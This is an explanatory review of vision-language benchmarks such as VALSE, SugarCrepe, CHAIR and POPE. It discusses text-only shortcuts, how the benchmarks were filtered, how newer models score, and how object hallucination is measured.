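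The divergence is 0 for items with swapped participants and 0.11 for those on spatial relations, but 0.47 for replaced actions, 0.63 for existence and 0.77 for plurality. The last three are higher than the 0.43 that the researchers found in a sample of FOIL-COCO. The figure for plurality is probably inflated, because there are 704 different phrases in only 851 items, so many occur once or twice and land on one side by chance. That can't explain the figure for existence, where only 25 phrases differ. The researchers used these numbers to show that removing rejected items had added little bias. The numbers are good evidence of that, but not that the frequencies matched to begin with.

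One of the counting tests has a divergence of 1 by design. Small numbers are more common in ordinary text, so a model may prefer them whatever the picture shows. To penalise this preference, the test uses only numbers of four or more in true captions and only numbers from zero to three in foils. A model that always picks the larger number would get every item right without the image.

These imbalances matter less if a model has never trained on VALSE, which is how the benchmark is meant to be used. They would matter a great deal if someone trained a model on one part of VALSE and tested it on the rest, as researchers did with FOIL-COCO.

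### Where text alone still beat the image

To look for remaining shortcuts, Parcalabescu and colleagues used two language models that can't process images, GPT-1 and GPT-2. For each item, they computed the perplexity of both sentences, which is lower when the model predicts a sentence better. They counted the item as correct if the true caption had the lower perplexity. They also tested five models that use images, and counted an item as correct if the model rated the true caption as the better match for the image. The table shows the results, with the best of those five models in the last column.

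| Test | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | Best model with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 61.8 | 58.0 | 95.6 |
| Plurality | 53.1 | 51.9 | 72.4 |
| Counting, balanced | 51.2 | 51.6 | 76.7 |
| Counting, small numbers | 48.7 | 49.8 | 80.2 |
| Counting, large numbers true | 69.5 | 45.3 | 77.3 |
| Spatial relations | 77.2 | 75.0 | 67.7 |
| Action replaced | 65.4 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Participants swapped | 72.2 | 76.9 | 68.6 |
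| Coreference, main set | 45.6 | 54.5 | 75.7 |
| Coreference, small set | 45.2 | 50.0 | 69.2 |
| Sample of FOIL-COCO | 77.5 | 80.7 | 88.8 |

On spatial relations, GPT-1 did better than every model that was given the picture, because the foils are often strange sentences in themselves. In one, a baby elephant walks on a larger elephant, and in another an airplane is "letting in white smoke". SpanBERT generated prepositions that fit many sentences but often don't fit the particular noun and verb. Swapping participants causes the same problem more obviously, as in a foil where a prize unveils people. Matching word frequencies can't fix those foils, because the strangeness comes from the word order.

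Both language models also scored well on the FOIL-COCO sample without training on it. FOIL-COCO therefore has plausibility bias as well as the distributional bias that Madhyastha and colleagues found, even though its foils were chosen to be likely under a captioning model.

A score of 75% on the spatial items is therefore not evidence of grounding. A score slightly above GPT-1's 77.2% doesn't show much either, since GPT-1 dates from 2018 and a newer language model might recognise more of the odd sentences. Reporting results separately for the items that text-only models get wrong would be more informative. For GPT-1, that leaves about 120 of the 535 spatial items, enough for a rough estimate. On plurality and on two of the three counting tests, text-only models were close to chance, so a score of 75% there would be better evidence of grounding.

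Later training experiments suggest that learning to solve FOIL-COCO doesn't carry over to other phenomena. *HNC* (2026), which presents another collection of altered captions, reports VALSE scores for two older models trained on FOIL-COCO. When judging sentences as true or false, ViLBERT got 50.9% and VisualBERT 50.2%. These scores would fit with the models having learned which nouns tend to make a caption false. But training on the new collection raised the scores only to 53.0% and 54.4%, so the models themselves may be partly responsible for the low scores.

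### What newer models score on VALSE

Newer models do much better when they can compare the caption and the foil. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, tested four text-generating models on all of VALSE and the FOIL-COCO sample. In one version, the prompt contained both sentences, and the model chose between them. In the other, the prompt contained one sentence, and the model classified it as matching the image or not. The best of the four, mPLUG-Owl3, averaged 88% when choosing between two sentences and 76% when classifying one. The table gives its results for five of the tests.

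| Test | Choosing between two | One sentence at a time | True captions accepted | Foils rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 96 | 95 | 91 | 98 |
| Plurality | 87 | 72 | 90 | 55 |
| Counting, large numbers true | 89 | 65 | 35 | 96 |
| Spatial relations | 84 | 59 | 93 | 25 |
| Participants swapped | 83 | 67 | 73 | 60 |

When judging one sentence at a time, mPLUG-Owl3 accepted three-quarters of the false spatial descriptions. BakLLaVA, an older model, averaged 83% when choosing between a true and a false caption but exactly 50% when judging single sentences, because it rejected all of them.

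Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the gap mainly to linguistic and plausibility biases, which a model can exploit more easily when it sees both sentences. Part of the gap may also come from a poorly set threshold for accepting a caption. Suppose a model rates the true caption as 90% likely to match and the foil as 80% likely. It chooses correctly between the two but accepts both when it sees them separately, even though its ratings may well depend on the image. The choice between two sentences can therefore overstate grounding because of language shortcuts, and the single-sentence version can understate it because of a bias toward answering "yes" or "no". Reporting both results makes it easier to tell which is happening.

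*FewMMBench* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 open models with up to nine billion parameters, on 250 items for each kind of task. The models chose between caption and foil, with and without solved examples in the prompt. Several models scored above 96% on VALSE's action items, and Idefics3-8B got every item right with eight examples in the prompt. Leading models often passed 90% on coreference, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 91% on plurality. Counting was harder, and the best models scored 74–77% on a mixture of items from VALSE and another source. The best models scored 78–79% on spatial relations, but fewer than half of those items came from VALSE.

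Parcalabescu and colleagues predicted in 2022 that models might solve the spatial and action items first, because those items have a plausibility bias. This has happened for actions. A score of 96% is far above the 77% that GPT-2 reached from text alone, so the models probably use the image to some extent, though better knowledge of which sentences are odd could explain part of the rise. The gains on plurality are more convincing evidence of image use, because GPT-1 and GPT-2 scored barely above chance there. The 26 models are small, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

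CLIP-style matching models still have trouble with the word "no". *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) reports that CLIP got 69.3% of the existence items right. Replacing CLIP's similarity score with an object detector's confidence raised accuracy to 82.2%, a gain of 12.9 points, plus or minus about five. The paper acknowledges that the detector may have been trained on COCO or Visual7W images, which could have given it an advantage on these pictures. ViLBERT 12-in-1, a model from 2020, had already reached 95.6% on the same items.

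None of these newer scores comes with a text-only result from a language model of similar age. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) looks for such shortcuts in 17 benchmarks, including VALSE.

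## Word order, attributes and relations: ARO, SugarCrepe and models that never see the image

A model can do well on FOIL-COCO by checking a caption's nouns against a list of the objects in the picture. Tests of compositionality are meant to rule this out by using captions that combine the same or similar words differently, such as "a black dog beside a white van" and "a white dog beside a black van". Both captions name the same objects and colours, so a model has to connect each colour with the right object.

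Using the same words in both captions doesn't prevent plausibility bias, though, because in many of these tests the false caption is the odder sentence.

### One caption against four reorderings

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, first tested whether image-text retrieval requires word order. They ran the usual retrieval test on COCO's Karpathy test split after shuffling all the words in each caption. BLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 69.0% of the images, compared with 81.4% for intact captions. CLIP fell from 50.3% to 34.1%. The researchers call such losses marginal, which understates CLIP's loss of about a third of its correct answers. Still, a model can evidently find many of the right captions without word order, because few captions in the pool share the same nouns.

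The ARO benchmark (Attribution, Relation and Order) has over 50,000 items in four parts. One part, COCO Order, uses COCO's images and captions. A model gets an image, its caption and four reorderings of that caption, and has to pick the original. The table shows the options for one caption.

| Option | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene |
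| All other words shuffled | remarkable scene behind a blue ball with a green chair |
| Groups of three words shuffled | a green chair remarkable scene with a blue ball behind |
| Words shuffled within each group | scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair |

Guessing would give 20%. CLIP scored 46%, BLIP was closer to chance, and a third model, FLAVA, was below it.

A person could answer most such items without the picture. The last two options aren't English sentences, and "a blue scene" is odd phrasing. *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether two text-only models could do the same. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. On nine of ten existing compositional tests, picking the caption with the higher text-only score beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

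CLIP's low score on COCO Order still clearly shows that it was insensitive to word order, because it missed more than half of the items even though most could be solved from the wording alone. A high score is ambiguous. Yuksekgonul's team trained CLIP further on COCO, adding false captions made by swapping words, and the resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 86%. It may have learned to connect word order with the picture, or merely to reject odd sentences.

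Hsieh and colleagues tested this by making false COCO captions with the older methods and comparing them with their own, more natural ones. On the old kind of swap, CLIP scored 68.8% after ordinary training on COCO and 94.5% after training against swapped captions. On the new kind, the same extra training raised the score only from 70.8% to 76.2%, while people scored 99.5%. Most of the improvement didn't carry over to captions that read well.

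### How SugarCrepe makes its false captions

Hsieh's team built SugarCrepe, a benchmark of 7,512 items divided into seven types. Each item has a COCO image, a caption written by a COCO worker and a false caption written by ChatGPT.

| Change | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 1,652 | "two adult bears" to "a flock of ducks" |
| Attribute replaced | 788 | "a blue bike" to "a red bike" |
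| Relation replaced | 1,406 | "near the kitchen" to "far from the kitchen" |
| Objects swapped | 246 | a cat on a laptop next to a person, or on a person next to a laptop |
| Attributes swapped | 666 | a pink shirt and a blue umbrella, or the reverse |
| Object added | 2,062 | "a red fire hydrant" to "a red fire hydrant and a trash can" |
| Attribute added | 692 | "a large white airplane" to "a large white and blue airplane" |

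To replace part of a caption, ChatGPT listed the caption's nouns, adjectives or relations, proposed a substitute for one of them, and wrote out the new sentence. The researchers made its output more random when it proposed substitutes, so that these would vary. For swaps, they first asked it whether any swap would make sense. They always asked for fluent, logical sentences. The benchmark has no shuffled captions, because these are rarely fluent, and no negated ones, because the words "no" and "not" would reveal which captions are wrong.

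The researchers then compared the new captions with the images and removed any that were still true, which could happen if "girl" replaced "child", for example.

In the last step, they discarded items until their two text-only models could no longer tell which caption was true. For each item $i$ with true caption $T_i^{p}$ and false caption $T_i^{n}$, they computed two gaps,

$$g_i^{(1)} = M_1(T_i^{p}) - M_1(T_i^{n}), \qquad g_i^{(2)} = M_2(T_i^{p}) - M_2(T_i^{n}),$$

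where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two models' scores, one for grammar and one for plausibility. A positive gap means that the model prefers the true caption. Both gaps lie between −1 and 1, so each item is a point in a square. The researchers divided the square into 100 by 100 cells and compared each cell with the one opposite it through the centre. They then randomly removed items from the fuller cell until both had the same number.

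Here is an invented example with 12 items and much larger cells:

| Plausibility gap | Grammar gap | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| −0.5 to 0 | −0.5 to 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 to −0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The top two rows are opposite cells, and so are the bottom two. Before the removal, the plausibility model scores the true caption higher in 9 of 12 items and the grammar model does so in 7 of 12. Afterwards, each scores it higher in 3 of 6, which is no better than guessing.

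On the finished benchmark, Vera scored between 49% and 50% on every type, and the grammar model scored exactly 50%. People scored 97–100%. None of the 17 CLIP models scored above 75% on either kind of swap, though several came close to the human score on replaced objects.

The procedure balances only the two scores it uses, so it can't remove a cue that neither score reflects. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that such cues might remain. One is caption length, because adding an object or attribute makes the false caption longer than the true one. Items with such additions make up 37% of the benchmark.

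### The 2025 audit

Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, surveyed 17 compositional benchmarks. They ran a language model on the captions of 12 and published detailed text-only results for three: SugarCrepe, VALSE and VL-Checklist. The language model was LLaMA2-13B. It splits a caption into $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a probability $p_t$ based on the tokens before it. From these probabilities, the researchers computed

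$$L_{\text{unnorm}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t, \qquad L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{L_{\text{unnorm}}}{n},$$

and counted an item as correct if the true caption had the higher value. The total, $L_{\text{unnorm}}$, tends to favour short captions, because each further token lowers it. The average per token, $L_{\text{norm}}$, corrects for length. Suppose a true caption has 8 tokens averaging −3, and the false one has 11 averaging −2.5. The totals are −24 and −27.5, so the total picks the true caption, but the average picks the false one.

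The researchers also trained two versions of their own small captioning model on a large collection of web captions, one on the captions alone and the other on images and captions. In the test, both versions were given only the two captions and chose the one with the higher average score per token. The researchers then tuned both versions on COCO and tested them again. In the table of SugarCrepe results, the captioner is the text-only version.

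| Change | CLIP | LLaMA, average | LLaMA, total | Blind captioner | Blind captioner tuned on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute added | 68.2 | 51.6 | 93.6 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Object added | 77.2 | 16.3 | 92.0 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Attribute replaced | 80.0 | 55.3 | 59.0 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| Relation replaced | 69.2 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 74.2 | 81.7 |
| Object replaced | 90.9 | 43.2 | 46.3 | 58.2 | 71.1 |
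| Attributes swapped | 64.0 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 76.7 | 78.8 |
| Objects swapped | 61.4 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 75.2 | 72.4 |
| Average of the seven | 72.9 | 52.5 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.3 |

The version that had trained with images did about the same, averaging 79.0% before tuning and 82.4% after.

Caption length explains LLaMA's results on added objects. Choosing captions by their total score is right 92.0% of the time. Choosing by average score is right only 16.3% of the time, so reversing those choices would be right 83.7% of the time. Length can't explain the captioner's success, because it also used the average. For added attributes, a likely explanation is that ChatGPT was prompted for a "plausible but uncommon" attribute, which a model can spot if it knows which descriptions are common in captions.

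The blind captioner's lead over CLIP comes from the added objects and attributes. On the other five types, it averages 71.0%, compared with CLIP's 73.1%. After tuning on COCO, it averages 75.8% on those five and passes CLIP without using the images.

The audit also shows that filtering a benchmark against particular models gives weak protection against others. SugarCrepe's grammar checker, a small language model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable, averaged 52.7%, close to chance, as intended. Two models of the same family, trained to judge whether two sentences or questions mean the same, averaged 67.8% and 68.5%, and one of them got 96.6% of the added objects right. A larger language model, Flan-T5-XL, averaged 79.5%. Udandarao and colleagues warn against relying on a single model as a filter, but the two that SugarCrepe used were not enough either.

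### What tuning on COCO captions changed

Tuning on COCO raised the captioner's average score on SugarCrepe by 3.5 points and its score on replaced objects by 12.9. COCO's workers wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so learning which objects the workers usually mention together and how they phrase their captions helps a model tell the two apart.

A more ordinary explanation would be that extra training made the captioner a better judge of captions in general. VL-Checklist provides a check, because its text comes from Visual Genome and other sources, not COCO's captions. There the captioner scored 79.1% before tuning and 78.2% after. (CLIP scored 71.6%, so text-only shortcuts are at least as serious in this benchmark, but they have nothing to do with COCO's style.)

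VALSE combines text from several sources, so it allows the same comparison within one benchmark. Tuning raised the captioner's score on two tests that use COCO captions, from 81.0% to 90.9% on the FOIL-COCO sample and from 75.1% to 83.1% on spatial relations. It lowered the score from 86.4% to 77.1% on swapped participants, whose text comes from another dataset, and from 60.5% to 55.1% on replaced actions. Coreference fits this pattern less well, because scores rose by 7 and 10 points although the altered word isn't part of a COCO caption. Overall, these results are good evidence that COCO's captions have a recognisable style that helps a model pick them out.

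Some of the gain could also come from memorisation. Udandarao and colleagues don't specify which COCO captions they used for tuning, and if these included the benchmarks' true captions, the model may have recognised individual sentences. Recognising them would help a model that receives the images just as much.

The blind models did less well on VALSE as a whole than on SugarCrepe. At least one of them beat CLIP on six of the 11 tests, but CLIP was ahead on existence, replaced actions and two of the three counting tests, and they tied on plurality. This comparison also favors the blind models, because it takes the best of six for each test. Only one of the six, LLaMA with the average per token, had a higher overall average than CLIP, 65.4% to 64.0%.

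### Solvable without the image, or solved without it?

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks do not effectively measure compositional understanding. Their results show that a high score isn't enough to establish grounding, but they don't show that CLIP used the shortcuts to get its scores.

CLIP scored 68.2% on added attributes, where always choosing the caption with the higher total likelihood scores 93.6%. CLIP would have scored much higher if it had relied on that cue. It was trained to match captions with images, not to predict the next word, so it doesn't directly measure how likely a sentence is. On replaced objects, CLIP scored 90.9% and the best blind model 71.6%. CLIP was therefore right and the blind model wrong on at least 19% of these items, most probably because CLIP used the image. On swaps, CLIP did worse than every blind model in the table, and its score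 alone is not enough to tell where its correct answers came from.

The shortcuts are a greater concern with models that contain a language model or were trained on COCO. Hsieh and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on COCO raised CLIP's score on SugarCrepe's tests of added objects and attributes from 75.1% to 85.6%. CLIP may have become better at matching words with pictures, or it may have learned COCO's style, as the blind captioner did.

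Scores for individual items can help separate these explanations. Suppose a blind model gets 80 of 100 items right, and two models that see the images also score 80%. The first gets 78 of the 80 items that the blind model got right, and 2 of the 20 that it got wrong. The second gets 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20. The first model's answers follow the wording, while the second is equally accurate whether or not the wording helps, so only the second model's results are evidence of grounding.

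Researchers can also give one model the same items with and without the image. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this using sentences with a missing word. In one example, the sentence is about women playing something on a beach. The text suggests volleyball, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball. The researchers took the items a model got wrong from the text alone and separated those it corrected after seeing the image from those where it kept its wrong answer.

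When Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong answer after seeing the image, it still confirmed in 92.9% of cases that the right thing (here, soccer) was in the image. But it rejected misleading statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, in only 16.1% of cases, compared with 59.8% when the image had led it to correct its answer. A model can thus recognise the relevant object and still answer from the text. The method can't show whether the image mattered for items that the model already gets right from the text, since the model could give the same answer without using the image.

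### Repairing the tests

The audit's main recommendations are to take true and false captions from the same source, provide several true or false captions per image, and test matching in both directions.

Adding more wrong captions doesn't help much if they still read oddly. COCO Order has five options, which lowers the score from random guessing to 20%, but a grammar checker can reject four ungrammatical captions almost as easily as one.

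Matching in both directions is a stronger safeguard. Each item has two images, $i_1$ and $i_2$, and two captions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and each caption is true of one image. If $s(c, i)$ is the model's score for a caption and an image, choosing the right caption for both images requires

$$s(c_1, i_1) > s(c_2, i_1) \quad \text{and} \quad s(c_2, i_2) > s(c_1, i_2).$$

A blind model gives a caption the same score whatever the image, so it cannot rank $c_1$ above $c_2$ for one image and $c_2$ above $c_1$ for the other. It therefore always fails, however unnatural one of the captions is. But someone has to find or make an image for which the altered caption is true, and COCO rarely contains one.

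Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, added a second true caption to SugarCrepe's items instead. The language model Mistral 7B rewrote each COCO caption in different words, so "A tractor and two boats beside the water" became "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". Two experts corrected the results. With $P_1$ and $P_2$ as the true captions and $N$ as the false one, a model gets an item right only if

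$$p(P_1 \mid I) > p(N \mid I) \quad \text{and} \quad p(P_2 \mid I) > p(N \mid I).$$

A random ranking of the three captions would put both true ones above the false one a third of the time. Recognizing COCO's style helps less than before, because a language model wrote one of the true captions as well as the false one. The researchers also removed all the items with added objects or attributes, because a second task compares the captions without the image, and an added detail can't be judged false from text alone. This also removed the items where length revealed the answer.

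The table compares CLIP with ALBEF, another image-text model, on both versions.

| Change | CLIP, SugarCrepe | CLIP, SugarCrepe++ | ALBEF, SugarCrepe | ALBEF, SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 90.9 | 86.8 | 93.0 | 76.3 |
| Attribute replaced | 80.3 | 65.6 | 84.7 | 56.4 |
| Relation replaced | 70.5 | 56.3 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| Attributes swapped | 65.0 | 45.2 | 69.3 | 36.8 |
| Objects swapped | 59.2 | 45.2 | 63.2 | 28.9 |

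Scores were bound to fall under SugarCrepe++'s stricter rule, so the change in ranking is more informative. ALBEF beats CLIP on all five types in SugarCrepe but loses to it on all five in SugarCrepe++, so its lead evidently depended on the exact wording of the true caption. People scored at least 96.7% on every type.

Benchmarks from 2026 balance the text of true and false captions more closely. *Auto-Comp* (2026) makes false captions by swapping attributes among the same objects. Three colours can be assigned to three objects in $3! = 6$ ways, so each true caption has five false ones with the same words. A check with a text-only language model found no clues in the text that marked these captions as false.

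*Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) presents SCoDA, which uses images and object annotations from Visual Genome instead of COCO captions. GPT-4o-mini phrases the true captions, and the false ones differ from them in a single object, attribute or relation. The researchers kept only false captions that two language models rated about as likely as the true one. They then removed items until three further text-only models were close to chance. Only 27–45% of the items with two options remained. In one group, Vera picked the true caption 72% of the time before the removal and 52% after it. For items with five options, the text-only models scored at or slightly below the 20% expected from guessing.

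SCoDA's balancing is still a form of filtering against chosen models, two of which do the same jobs as SugarCrepe's filters. The audit's results suggest checking such a benchmark with text-only models that were not used to build it.

### What recent models score

Gandhi and colleagues also ran 15 models on SugarCrepe. The table shows some of the results next to scores on SCoDA's pairs of short captions, each of which tests one object, attribute or relation.

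| Model | SugarCrepe | SCoDA, short captions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 81.0 | 69.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 84.4 | 74.2 |
| CE-CLIP (CLIP trained against false captions) | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| BLIP | 92.9 | 80.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 91.3 | 86.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.9 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.7 | 89.8 |

Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. The same version of CLIP got 72.9% on SugarCrepe in the audit and 81.0% here. The way scores are averaged can explain part of such a difference. The audit weights its seven types equally, and weighting them by number of items would raise CLIP's score to 76.5%.

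Qwen3-VL-8B scores about 12 points higher than the best text-only model in the audit, which suggests that it uses the images, but a newer language model might also find more cues in the text. Its SCoDA score is better evidence, because text-only models score near 50% there. Qwen3-VL-8B does almost equally well on SCoDA's full captions, which combine several objects, attributes or relations. People score about 94% on both kinds of caption.

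CE-CLIP, a variant of CLIP that scores higher on SugarCrepe, became better at recognising individual details but not at keeping track of them in combination. Gandhi and colleagues define the integration gap as the share of accuracy a model loses when the same detail appears in a full caption instead of a short one. Of the CLIP variants they tested, CE-CLIP gains the most over CLIP on SugarCrepe, but its integration gap is 3.7%, compared with CLIP's 2.3%.

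*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026), the hardest of the new tests, requires models to match images to captions and captions to images. It starts with 80 computer-generated scenes and uses an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as the colour of a tin. This gives 1,776 pairs of nearly identical images, each image with its own caption. A model gets an item right only if both correct image-caption matches score higher than both wrong ones, which would happen by chance 16.7% of the time. All 22 CLIP-style models tested scored below that. The best, a version of SigLIP 2, got 13.9%, although it scored 84.3% on SugarCrepe and 75.8% on SugarCrepe++.

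Delisle and Perona suggest that the apparent progress on earlier benchmarks was probably an artefact of how those benchmarks were designed. That goes too far, because Delisle and Perona's test is also harder in other ways. The two images in a pair differ in only 8% of their pixels on average, and a model may miss so small a change even if it handles larger ones correctly.

They also infer from very low scores on swapped colours, at most 5.8% for 21 of the 22 models, that the models systematically prefer the wrong combination. But a fixed preference for one caption or one image is enough to push a score below chance, even if the model has no preference for wrong combinations. A model that never sees the image would score zero on this test because it always favours the same caption.

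Text-generating models can do better. On 200 of the items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0% and 13.0%. These models chose between two options in a prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first but only 30.0% when it came second. Because of this order effect, the researchers ran each question in both orders and averaged the results. Much stronger models were available by the time the study appeared, so these scores are not an upper limit for current systems.

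## Objects that are not in the picture: CHAIR and POPE

In tests such as SugarCrepe, a model judges finished sentences. A model that writes its own description can also fail by mentioning something that isn't in the picture. Researchers call this object hallucination and often measure it with one of two tests built on COCO. CHAIR checks a model's captions for invented objects. In POPE, the model answers direct questions about whether an object is in the picture.

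### How CHAIR counts invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which consists of two scores:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

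A program finds the objects named in a caption by turning plurals into singulars and looking up each word in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 categories, so "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as a single term so that the phrase doesn't count as a mention of a dog.

For a photograph of a woman on the phone, a captioning model called Neural Baby Talk generated "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". CHAIR finds a person, a cell phone and a bench in this caption. The picture shows no bench, so CHAIR$_i$ is 1/3 and CHAIR$_s$ is 1/1. Another model, TopDown, generated "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which scores zero on both metrics, where lower is better. Together the two captions have a CHAIR$_i$ of 1/5 and a CHAIR$_s$ of 1/2.

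CHAIR counts an object as present if it appears in the image's labels or in any of its five captions. Some correct words would count as errors if CHAIR used only the labels. COCO has a "dining table" category, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, which the workers didn't label. The bicycle in the car-park photograph would count as a hallucination if CHAIR used only the captions. Rohrbach and colleagues report that using either source alone gave higher hallucination rates, and that the increase was mostly spurious.

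Merging the sources makes the scoring somewhat lenient. If one captioner writes "coffee table", the program adds a dining table to the answer key, and a model that mentions a dining table is marked correct. Objects that captioners name by mistake also count as correct answers.

### Training for CIDEr

The caption with the invented bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, and the correct one scored 0.54. A phrase such as "sitting on a" that matches the reference captions can raise the score more than the wrong noun after it lowers it. The false caption also scored higher on SPICE, while the true one scored slightly higher on METEOR.

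Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning models trained to predict the next word of human captions with versions trained by reinforcement learning to maximise CIDEr. The table shows the results on the Karpathy test images, with CIDEr multiplied by 100 and hallucination measured by CHAIR$_s$.

| Model | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, trained for CIDEr | Hallucinating captions, ordinary training | Hallucinating captions, trained for CIDEr |
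|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

TopDown gained almost ten points of CIDEr, while the share of its captions with hallucinated objects rose by more than half. FC improved on both measures, but three of the five models hallucinated more objects as their CIDEr scores rose, so a higher CIDEr score doesn't guarantee better grounding. Conversely, another model learned to write captions that a second network couldn't distinguish from human ones, which lowered its CIDEr score from 100.4 to 79.3 and its share of captions with hallucinated objects from 10.7% to 8.2%.

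Models tended to hallucinate more when objects appeared in unfamiliar combinations. On a split of COCO in which no pair of objects occurs in both the training and the test captions, 11.3% of TopDown's captions contained hallucinated objects, compared with 8.4% on the usual split. FC's share rose from 15.4% to 21.3%. Neural Baby Talk's fell, but its object detector had trained on images from the test set. With all training examples of certain objects withheld instead, TopDown's share was 12.1%.

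These results suggest that the models partly relied on which words usually go together. To check this, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding text alone. When describing a plate of food with broccoli, one captioner wrongly added a fork. The text-only model's top prediction at that point was also "fork", while the image-only model's top predictions didn't include a fork. Captioners that hallucinated more generally made errors more like those of the text-only model.

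### Why CHAIR depends on caption length

Captioning models in 2018 wrote about nine words per image. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) applied CHAIR to newer models that write much longer text. They asked for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. With the second prompt, LLaVA's answers were about 40% longer, and its CHAIR$_s$ rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. LLaVA's CHAIR$_i$ was lower than MultiModal-GPT's with the first prompt but higher with the second.

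Length alone raises CHAIR$_s$. If each object a model mentions has a probability $h$ of being invented, and the errors are independent, a caption with $n$ objects contains at least one invention with probability

$$1-(1-h)^n.$$

If each object a model mentions has an independent probability $h$ of 5% of being hallucinated, the chance that a caption includes at least one hallucinated object is 10% for two objects and 40% for ten, although the model is equally reliable per object in both cases. LLaVA's longer descriptions were also less accurate per object, with CHAIR$_i$ rising from 10.5% to 18.8%.

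CHAIR also doesn't penalize captions for leaving objects out. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model could name one object correctly, write "A natural scene" for every other image, and get a perfect score. Something close to this happened in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026), which tried to reduce hallucination by editing a model's internal weights. Edits to the early layers broke the model so badly that its captions no longer mentioned any COCO object, and its CHAIR$_s$ score improved by 28.8 points, apparently to zero.

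### POPE's yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid CHAIR's dependence on prompts and response length. They took 500 COCO validation images with more than three labelled objects and, without using the captions, wrote six questions for each in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three questions name labelled objects, and three name objects that are not among the labels.

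POPE has three versions, which choose the absent objects differently:

- The random version picks any categories missing from the image's labels.
- The popular version picks the categories that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- The adversarial version picks the categories that most often appear together with the objects in the image. For a desk with a laptop and a mouse, that might be a keyboard.

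Each version has 3,000 questions. All three share the same 1,500 "yes" questions, so at most 6,000 of the 9,000 questions are distinct. A model's score can therefore differ between versions only because of the "no" questions. InstructBLIP answered 88.7% of the random version correctly, 81.4% of the popular version and 74.4% of the adversarial version. It must therefore have answered "no" for about 84%, 69% and 55% of the absent objects.

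The main score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (how many of the model's "yes" answers are correct) with recall $R$ (how many of the present objects it affirms):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667. MultiModal-GPT got this score on two of the versions by answering "yes" to every question. A model that always answers "no" gets an F1 of zero, although it answers just as many questions correctly. The two F1 scores are very different even though neither model's answers depend on the image, and an F1 in the high 0.60s is no evidence that a model uses the image.

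Li and colleagues concluded that POPE is more stable than CHAIR, but part of their evidence is weak because it comes from a model that gave nearly the same answer to every POPE question. They tested LLaVA with four wordings of the question and four requests for a caption. The standard deviation was 0.78 points for its F1 on POPE and 3.22 for its CHAIR$_i$. LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of POPE's questions, which kept all four F1 scores within two points of 66.7, the score for always answering "yes".

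### Wrong labels and the ranking of models

POPE's answer key is only as accurate as COCO's labels. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check the labels behind every question and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each.

| Questions | Label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" (same in all versions) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Answer "no", random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Answer "no", popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
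| Answer "no", adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |
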